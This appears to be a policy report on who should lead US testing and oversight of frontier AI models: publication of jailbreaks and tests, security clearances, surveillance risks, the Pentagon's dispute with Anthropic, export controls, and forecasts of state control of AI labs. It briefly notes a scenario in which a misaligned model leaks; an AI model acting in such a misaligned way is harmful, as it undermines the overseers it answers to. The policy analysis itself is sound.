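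Delayed release suits secrets that lose their value quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Testers could similarly publish a jailbreak once the developer had blocked it, and release test questions once most new models could solve them. The delay has to be short because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. The reasons for the DES encryption tables took 17 years to come out, which would be too long here. Late publication still helps people find mistakes in a test's method, but it can't help customers who had to choose a model before then.

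A late release also gives officials time to alter the threshold or the test plan after seeing the results. To guard against this, they could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that sets out both, before the test begins. The hash doesn't reveal what the document says, but once the document is released, anyone could use the hash to confirm that officials hadn't changed it.

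Unclassified summaries are quicker and probably offer the most benefit for the least risk, provided they contain numbers. A useful summary would give the number of attempts and successes, how much computing was allowed, whether safeguards were on, and whether any testers disagreed. A reader could then repeat the calculation for Mythos Preview without seeing the test questions.

Unclassified summaries depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the doubts in the classified version. Even accurate summaries may fail to persuade. In 1978, the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the NSA's role in the design of DES and published a summary clearing the agency of tampering. Because the summary did not explain why the tables in DES were chosen, many cryptographers remained suspicious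 for another decade.

Cleared reviewers can examine the evidence itself and catch errors before the government acts, which is their strongest advantage. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who hold clearances and advise the government, reviewed the weapons laboratories' secret research on how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons last. It published a short summary concluding that most types should last at least 100 years, well above earlier official estimates of 45 to 60 years. Congress could then use the summary to question plans for new weapons, without learning how the old ones worked. The independent assessors proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could do something similar for AI models.

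The agency under review usually decides what the reviewers see and which of their conclusions the public may read. A few reviewers can't replace the thousands of people who may notice a problem in a published test, as two Microsoft employees did in 2007. Reviewers would be more useful if the law let them choose which tests to inspect, rerun a sample of them and send a dissent to Congress without the agency's approval.

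## Security clearances and who can do the work

Anyone who runs or reviews a classified test needs a security clearance, which takes months to get and excludes nearly everyone who isn't a US citizen. The NSA requires US citizenship and a top-secret clearance for all its jobs. A civilian institute can decide job by job whether to require them, so in principle it can recruit from a wider group.

### How a person gets a clearance

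To apply for a clearance, a person needs a federal agency or approved contractor to sponsor them for a particular job, according to USFCR's guide for contractors, *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026). The applicant then fills in a long form about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, investigates most clearance applicants. It checks records and, for top-secret jobs, interviews the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then decides whether to trust the person. The adjudicator considers whether a debt or a foreign relative could expose the applicant to pressure, but neither is automatically disqualifying. DCSA makes 85% of the government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

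After that, automated systems keep checking records for signs of trouble, such as an arrest. This "continuous vetting" has almost entirely replaced periodic reinvestigations. It also creates work. The number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government.

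Some AI testing jobs also require access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that agencies guard separately because it could reveal their sources and methods. The agency that controls the information decides who gets access, and no published figure shows how long that decision takes, according to Jones in *DCSA Processing Times*.

### How long it takes

The figures below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), except those for contractors. DCSA gave the contractor figures at a meeting, and ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, reported them.

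| Average number of days | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Official target for the whole process | 40 | 75 |
| Whole process, defense contractors, all cases, April–June 2026 | 197 | 243 |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April–June 2026 | 11 | 24 |

The contractor figures are higher partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that the government-wide average also covers a very large number of military recruits. Contractors' top-secret cases took 97 days to investigate and 126 to adjudicate, so hiring more investigators would shorten less than half of the wait.

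None of these numbers is very reliable. The council's two documents for the same quarter give different averages for the fastest 90% of top-secret investigations: 67 days in one and 60 in the other. Jones also reports that when the Government Accountability Office checked 42 timeliness statistics from 2024, it found 36 inaccurate. The agencies say they have since corrected the method.

### Who can't get one

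Executive Order 12968 of 1995 limits clearances to US citizens, but a foreigner with a rare skill that the government urgently needs can receive a Limited Access Authorization. This authorization covers one project, ends with it, and allows access only up to the secret level, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. It also excludes intelligence and restricted nuclear data, so it would be of little use for the most sensitive AI tests.

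The effect depends on how many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, which has to be estimated. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked at authors at US institutions whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2019. Of these, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China and 11% in India. First degrees indicate where researchers came from, but many of those from abroad may since have become US citizens.

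Broader data allow a rough estimate. AAU, an association of research universities, quotes figures showing that 57% of doctoral-level computer and mathematical scientists working in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that 54% of foreign-born science and technology workers from the 30 main countries of origin were citizens. If the remaining 46%, who were not citizens, is also the share among the foreign-born computer and mathematical scientists, about 26% of all doctoral-level scientists in those fields would be foreign nationals (0.57 × 0.46).

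The share of noncitizens is probably higher among younger researchers, who have had less time to naturalize. Foreign nationals earn nearly half of AI-related doctorates from US universities, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025). A quarter to a half is therefore a reasonable range for AI researchers, but none of these sources has a separate figure for safety researchers.

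### Pay and lost candidates

Federal pay limits recruitment whether or not a job requires a clearance. In December 2025 CAISI advertised a research scientist job at $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST. The top of that range was the limit on most federal salaries. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice that limit in total compensation, and senior researchers five times or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That would be about $390,000 and $976,000. A candidate willing to take half the pay may be less willing to also wait five months for a clearance.

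The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of vetting, but doesn't say how many. In its previous quarterly report, it acknowledged that it had no quantitative data on applicants' complaints. It plans to start collecting survey data in December 2027. Until then, any estimate of how many AI testers have been lost to vetting delays is a guess.

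### Hiring a team of ten

Suppose an overseer offers jobs to its ten favorite candidates for a testing team. The calculation rests on six assumptions:

1. All ten would accept government pay.
2. Either 26% or 50% are foreign nationals, the two ends of the range above.
3. An independent research center could hire any of them, but the civil service hires only citizens, which is generally the rule.
4. One in ten citizens gives up while waiting for a clearance. This is a guess.
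5. Nobody already has a clearance, and everyone who stays in the process gets one.
6. Top-secret clearances take 148 days, and people can start unclassified work after 24.

| | Research center, no clearance | Civil service, no clearance | Civil service, top-secret clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number hired if 26% are foreign nationals | 10 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Average number hired if 50% are foreign nationals | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
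| Days before unclassified work | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Days before classified work | Not allowed | Not allowed | 148 |

On these assumptions, the team loses far more people to the citizenship requirement than to the wait for clearances, and civil service hiring would exclude those people anyway. Moving the jobs from the NSA to CAISI and dropping the clearance would bring back less than one person, while hiring through an independent center would bring back three to five. The result is sensitive to the guess about dropouts. If a third of the citizens gave up, the team would lose about two and a half people to the clearance alone in the 26% case.

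If all the work is classified, each person loses another 124 days, which adds up to about three and a half years across a full team of ten. The wait would probably be longer, since the 148-day figure excludes the slowest cases and perhaps the separate decision on access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

CAISI avoids the wait for a clearance in some jobs by accepting only people who already have a top-secret clearance with SCI access. Its notices for an offensive-cyber expert, published by NIST, and for a biologist to lead chemical and biological evaluations both require this. Within the Defense Department, accepting someone who already has a clearance takes about two days. But most people with the clearance CAISI requires got it through defense, intelligence or contracting work, so for these jobs CAISI recruits from much the same group as the NSA.

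### After hiring

People with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) sign a lifelong agreement to submit for review anything they plan to publish that contains SCI or that they have reason to believe derives from it. The agency has 30 working days to respond. A tester could still publish a paper based on public knowledge, but one who has read a classified report on a foreign weapons program may find it hard to tell whether an idea for a new test came from that report or from a journal.

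The Supreme Court upheld agreements requiring prepublication review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book without review, and the government took his earnings even though it didn't claim that the book contained secrets. NIST, a civilian agency, also reviews staff papers before publication, but its editorial board checks them mainly for quality.

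Cleared staff can talk to outside colleagues about unclassified work, but they have to report foreign travel and close or continuing relationships with foreign nationals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) extended these rules to contractors. Staff don't normally have to report casual conversation at a conference. Because the field has so many foreign researchers, however, they could have to report a friendship with a former classmate, and some may avoid the contact to be safe.

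Separating cleared and uncleared staff inside a laboratory can slow the work more directly. Cleared staff do secret work in secure rooms, without their phones or an ordinary internet connection. Suppose an uncleared engineer writes the software for a hacking test, and cleared colleagues run it with secret questions. If the software fails, she can't look at the full record of the run to find out why. Her colleagues have to reproduce the fault with data that isn't secret, or find a cleared engineer who can fix it.

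### How Britain differs

British vetting also has several levels. A Security Check allows regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview, allows regular access to top-secret material. British rules put more weight on how long someone has lived in the country, because investigators need a history they can check. Departments commonly look for about five years' residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. The intelligence agencies require British citizenship, but many other government jobs are open to Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans.

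In its job advertisements, UK AISI has typically required only the basic government check, preferred candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and reserved higher clearances for particular roles. It has also encouraged foreigners to apply. These policies probably helped the institute hire quickly, though its money and its access to models helped too. British vetting can be slow, and the National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the vetting service was missing its targets.

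### Ways to reduce the cost

Supporters of security leadership can reply that few people have to wait five months to start work. According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80% of workers going through vetting can start after a preliminary decision, although only half of agencies supplied data. That decision doesn't give them access to classified files. Contractors can get temporary access to some classified information, but as Jones explains, this access normally lasts no more than a year, excludes foreigners, and doesn't cover restricted nuclear data without a completed secret-level decision. The government can also withdraw it without an appeal.

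Putting a small cleared group inside an open institute would further reduce the number of people who need clearances. Most parts of biological and cyber tests probably don't need classified information, so two cleared people in a team of ten might be enough. The other eight could include foreigners if the institute could hire them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements, which NIST has long used for foreign scientists. The risk is that the two cleared members could raise an alarm that the others can't check.

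AI companies could also use their own cleared staff, who could at least hear why the government was worried about a model. Those staff would often need uncleared colleagues to fix the model, so the government would still have to write a version of its finding that those colleagues could read. Classified work may soon become easier for smaller companies and universities. NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors, describes an arrangement that lets them use a provider's secure systems instead of building their own.

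It might also make sense to clear outside experts before an emergency, since the great majority of Americans with AI security skills work outside the government, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). But contractor rules make this difficult, because companies may seek clearances only for the people they need and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

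### Does vetting keep spies out?

Despite these drawbacks, vetting can reduce the risk that a tester with access to an unreleased model will help a foreign state steal it. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he had secret ties to Chinese companies. The clearance form's questions about foreign business interests are meant to reveal such ties, and a false answer is a crime.

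But vetting often fails to catch insiders who spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests during the nine years he spied for Moscow. Vetting also does nothing to stop outsiders. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites a 2023 theft of design details from OpenAI to support fears of Chinese espionage, but the thief was a hacker who got into the company's messaging system.

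Citizenship is a crude test of loyalty. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at US institutions six years later. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, which is not evidence of spying, though one of them founded the company that makes the Kimi models. Suspicion also does harm. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

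An overseer can get some of this protection without clearances. It could run background checks on everyone who handles model weights, whatever their nationality, and apply the usual controls against insider threats. Those measures would protect the model while leaving the test results unclassified.

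## Whether security leadership enlarges executive and surveillance power

If the NSA led the oversight of frontier AI, it might use the models it tests to spy or hack. Vetting may stop a dishonest tester from misusing a model, but it can't stop the agency itself. The NSA's influence over releases would also give the defense secretary and the President power over AI companies. Because so much of the NSA's work is classified, judges and members of Congress might not learn of any abuse until long afterwards.

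### An agency that both protects and attacks

The NSA has two missions. It collects foreign intelligence by intercepting communications and breaking into networks, and it protects American military and intelligence systems from countries that do the same. The missions conflict whenever the agency finds a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, because fixing it would also protect the NSA's targets, while keeping it secret would leave the software open to anyone else who finds the flaw.

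The government settles these conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and Homeland Security. They weigh how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and what the government could learn by exploiting it. If they can't agree, they vote, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret. The charter favors disclosure, but the NSA runs the board's secretariat, and an agreement with a foreign government or a company can keep a flaw out of the process.

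The government disclosed 39 flaws this way in fiscal year 2023. It didn't publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell how often intelligence agencies get their way. A process on this scale would also struggle with an AI model that finds hundreds of flaws in a week. Officials might have to decide most cases without much discussion, which would give the NSA's own preference more weight. The NSA could be similarly tempted to leave jailbreaks unfixed. If foreign officials use an American model, the agency may prefer that the developer not fix a jailbreak that makes the model reveal their data.

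AI also makes the data agencies already hold more useful. The NSA acknowledged in January 2024 that it buys some records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial sellers without a warrant. Analysts could not read all these records, but a model could go through them and piece together a person's contacts and habits. Two civil-liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), argue in a court brief that using AI on the government's huge data collections can invade privacy, chill speech and make discriminatory profiling easier, and that existing law is inadequate.

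The NSA could do all of this without leading oversight, since it can buy a model like any other customer. But leading would give it access before its targets could use the same model to repair their systems. It would also give the government more bargaining power when a developer tried to limit what the NSA could do with the model.

### Telegrams and telephone records

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that for about 30 years three telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams. The NSA had also searched its intercepts for the names of more than a thousand Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War. No court had approved either program. The companies had cooperated voluntarily, relying on the government's assurances, so keeping AI testing voluntary,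 as it is today, does little to protect the public.

Congress responded by setting up permanent intelligence committees in both houses. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a court to approve certain kinds of surveillance.

These checks didn't prevent the NSA from collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, a program that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. The special court had been approving the collection in secret since 2006, after hearing only the government's side. A few months before the disclosure, the Director of National Intelligence told an open Senate hearing that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Members of the intelligence committee knew this was false but couldn't say so because the program was classified.

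The checks on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records worked much better once the program was public. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the program, and Congress passed a law ending it. The law also required the special court to appoint outside advisers in cases that raised new questions, or explain why it hadn't. The government had to review the court's important opinions for release.

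The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, helped make the case for reform in 2014, when it found no instance in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In January 2025 Trump fired three of its members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. A judge ordered two of them reinstated that May, but an appeals court suspended the order, and the board still had only one member at the end of the year. Without a quorum it can't open new investigations or issue formal findings.

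### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic concerned surveillance. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

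The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It explains that the two bans were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth warned, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or it might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential to national security.

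Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in a social media post and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The department issued the formal designations in early March, under two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers.

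Congress wrote safeguards into one of these laws, passed in 2010 to deal with sabotage. The Secretary must consult his procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence undersecretary. The government's main evidence was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, another undersecretary, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government later abandoned that claim and argued that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Michael is now one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

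Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She noted that officials were meanwhile discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Neither ruling obliged the Pentagon to remain a customer, and the preliminary order by Lin (2026) expressly left it free to switch to other AI companies.

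The lawsuit also narrowed Hegseth's announcement. The Justice Department told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### A second court disagrees

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

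The courts disagreed partly because the laws were worded differently. The 2018 statute in the Washington case covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that manipulation needn't be malicious. In its view, the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

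The courts also read the facts differently. Lin saw punishment for public criticism, while the majority in Washington thought Hegseth was responding to failed contract talks. The majority excused the lack of prior notice because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm worries about where the ruling could lead, and asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk too.

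In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute makes a serious argument for the government's side. It contends that officials who answer to the President and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without meaning harm. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason for it to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, as the Washington ruling allows it to do. It doesn't justify Trump's order to agencies that have nothing to do with war.

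Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

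The Pentagon acted against Anthropic as a buyer, and its powers over suppliers are separate from the NSA's testing. But the NSA Director works for the defense secretary. If the Director could also hold back a model, a future secretary could make a much stronger threat in a contract dispute. The arrangement could also weaken safety. An overseer would normally want a model to refuse some requests, but developers might hesitate to train those refusals if the overseer's own department could treat them as manipulation. The court majority in Washington relied partly on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude. Its ruling concerned military tasks that the Pentagon considered authorized, so it wouldn't obviously cover a refusal to help a terrorist make a weapon.

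### Commerce's controls on Mythos and Fable

The June order restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon, whose report of a jailbreak prompted the order, is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models, so the order could both hurt and help it commercially.

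Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence over the President involving Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent, several business leaders and David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence, although his department signed the order. The government's first response reportedly also involved National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau and three White House aides. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, who may exaggerate their own side's importance. The Brennan Center notes suspicions that Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon played a part. Allies of the administration deny this, and the evidence made public so far doesn't settle it.

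Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Around this time, Sam Altman of OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor, objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

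The 30 June letter that ended the controls also recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

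Commerce obtained the promises, which may all be sensible, while two of Anthropic's most important products were under restriction. No statute or public rule required them, and the public learned of them because reporters saw the letter. The government could therefore influence Anthropic's later releases without issuing another order. The White House's reported request in September to keep new models from UK AISI suggests that Washington could achieve a lot through requests alone.

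### Is a civilian department safer?

Moving oversight out of the Pentagon wouldn't by itself keep it from being used politically. A civilian department issued the June controls, and the White House reportedly removed CAISI's director and stopped the center from publishing.

Civilian agencies' response to Trump's February post about Anthropic is further evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that eight agencies, including the Treasury, State and Energy departments, unlawfully ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most within hours. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as an independent regulator, banned Claude the next day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build a safeguard against nuclear misuse, sent the company stop-work orders.

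The law an official uses can matter more than the official's department. In one respect, the Pentagon's action faced stronger checks than Commerce's. The procurement laws required written findings, and the California lawsuit made internal emails and memos public. Commerce issued its directive in a private letter, under a statute that largely exempts export controls from ordinary court review.

The choice of department still affects surveillance. Commerce has no signals-intelligence mission and doesn't break into foreign networks, so it has much less reason to keep a flaw secret or to punish a company for refusing to help watch Americans. A president can order Commerce to share its access with the NSA, but more people would have to take part, and some might object. Neither case gives much reason to trust a civilian lead with leverage over companies. However, both involve one company and one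 administration, and a president less inclined to such fights might use either agency more carefully.

### Committees, inspectors general and a special court

Defenders of the NSA reply that it faces more specialized supervision than Commerce does. By law, the congressional intelligence committees must be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and their members and staff can examine secrets that most of Congress never sees. Since 2014, the NSA's inspector general has required Senate confirmation. Commerce also has an inspector general and oversight committees, but it has no equivalent of the special surveillance court.

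These checks have sometimes worked in secret, and a court that sees the evidence can do more than a public hearing at which officials decline to answer. In 2011 the special court ruled that part of the NSA's internet collection violated the Constitution because it took in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The NSA changed the program two years before the public learned of the ruling.

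But this system wasn't designed for judging commercial products. The special court approves surveillance and has no authority over whether the NSA has labeled a model fairly. It's also unclear whether testing an American company's model counts as an intelligence activity, so the duty to inform the committees may not cover it. Inspectors general can investigate waste and abuse in almost any program, but the President can remove them. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17, including the Defense Department's.

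Congress could extend the system by giving the committees every test result and letting a company appeal a label to judges who can read classified evidence. The NSA might then face closer supervision than Commerce did in June. That supervision would still be mostly secret, however, and the telephone program lasted for years under similar supervision.

### Protections that would matter under either lead

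A law could prohibit the overseer from using a test copy of a model for intelligence, policing or military operations, and require it to keep a log that an inspector general could check. If the NSA wanted the model for its own work, it would have to obtain it separately, on terms that the developer could refuse. The overseer would have to report any software flaws the model found during testing to the software's maker by a fixed deadline. Officials outside the agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret would have to approve any exception, and the government would publish the number of exceptions each year.

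The people who review a model should have no part in buying it. Otherwise an official who wants better contract terms can hint at a slow or unfavorable review. This applies to the Commerce Department as well, because it and the rest of the government also buy models.

Procedural rules need a penalty for ignoring them. In the California case, the government conceded that it had made procedural errors under the 2010 law. In the Washington case, the majority treated procedural lapses as harmless because following the steps would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By that reasoning, the more firmly an official has made up his mind, the less the procedure protects the company. Congress could instead provide that a restriction has no effect if the official skips a required step, and allow a short-term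 emergency order when there is no time for the full procedure.

Finally, the overseer could be required to record every approach about a particular model from the White House, members of Congress or rival companies, and to give the record to the committees that supervise it. Any promises a company makes in return for access would be in writing and, apart from real secrets, public. A president could still press for a particular result, but the head of the agency could cite these requirements when refusing, and a judge could ask to see who had contacted the agency before it decided.

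## Forecasts that security agencies will take over frontier AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Two years later the NSA gained a formal role in judging models, a much smaller role than building them.

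People use "takeover" to mean taking over either the oversight of frontier AI or its development. A security agency takes over oversight if it judges the companies' models and decides what happens next. Drug regulators have this kind of role, since they decide which medicines go on sale without running the companies that invent them. A security agency takes over development if it also decides what the companies build, who works on it and who may use it.

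### What the forecasters wrote

In *IV. The Project*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself or helping novices make biological weapons, to turn the mood in Washington somber in about 2026 or 2027. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies might add to the alarm. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

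He thought the government didn't have to own the companies and might instead deal with them through contracts and a joint venture, as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. He said his main claim was descriptive, though he also argued that startups can't keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control such a powerful weapon. He had little interest in which agency should run evaluations, because he expected a warlike crisis in which careful tests and standards would be too slow.

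The idea spread. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", named after the program that built the atomic bomb. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, uses securitization theory to argue that Aschenbrenner's framing of AI as a national-security issue is dangerous. This worry about his influence is reasonable, but it doesn't make the forecast less likely to come true.

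*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts buying much more of OpenBrain's AI. In February 2027 the company shows the government a model it has decided not to release, and officials care most about the model's hacking ability. The President declines to nationalize the company. But after China steals the model, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

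In May 2027 the department's contract gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to get a security clearance. In August the White House makes a contingency plan to give OpenBrain other companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defense. In October, after a leak about a misaligned model, government employees join a committee that helps manage the company. Most of the government's control in the scenario comes from a contract and so needs no new law. According to the scenario, its forecasts become much less certain after 2026, and AI could plausibly advance up to about five times faster or slower.

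In *Soft Nationalization*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted a slower process in which the government would gradually add controls as its security worries grew, and would own the companies only as a last resort. They listed 13 groups of possible controls, including limits on customers, vetting of staff, classification of research and government shareholdings. They thought full nationalization unlikely because the parent companies were worth more than $1 trillion each and had built their business plans around AI.

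A reader objected that a government frightened enough by superintelligence would overcome the legal and economic obstacles. Convergence Analysis replied that ownership would add little if the government already controlled the uses that mattered to it, such as cyber operations and weapons.

### Forecasts with numbers

Few forecasters have given a probability, and those who have were mostly asked about development. At a workshop run by IAPS, *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, a research institute's project, participants considered a very advanced kind of AI that they called AIR-10. If an American project built it first, by 2035, they put the chance of that project being led by the government at 34% on average. The full report, *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, divides this figure by route:

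| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium led by the government | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalized company | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

Nationalization and compulsion together make up about a fifth of the total, which fits Cheng and Katzke's view better than the idea of a military takeover of labs. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

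On the forecasting site Metaculus, 82 people gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029. Another 72 gave a 10% chance that it would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. Both questions opened in June 2025, ten months before Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, so the forecasts may not reflect it. The veto question doesn't name an agency, so a veto for the Commerce Department would presumably count.

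Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi thought it less likely than not that the government would take "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. They put the chance at 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). Octagon AI later reported a 40% chance and a jump of nine percentage points on 18 April.

### How oversight could turn into direction

The three older forecasts share a mechanism, although none of them sets it out in exactly these steps.

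In these forecasts, the takeover starts when a model gains an ability with military value, such as hacking, which can be used both to protect a country's networks and to attack an enemy's. Officials are alarmed by what the model can do and by the fact that a private company has it. They then restrict access, because a public release would also reach adversaries.

Overseeing frontier AI involves deciding which models to restrict and which customers to trust. Security agencies can offer intelligence and secure computers for this work, and they want to do it. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models.

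In the last step, the agency moves from overseeing the company to directing it. An agency that depends on a model for its own operations wants a say in the model's abilities, its security and who works on it. The company needs the agency's goodwill to release products and win contracts, so it finds these requests hard to refuse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a more forceful route, in which the President uses the Defense Production Act to monopolize the necessary computing power. The paper adds that experts disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

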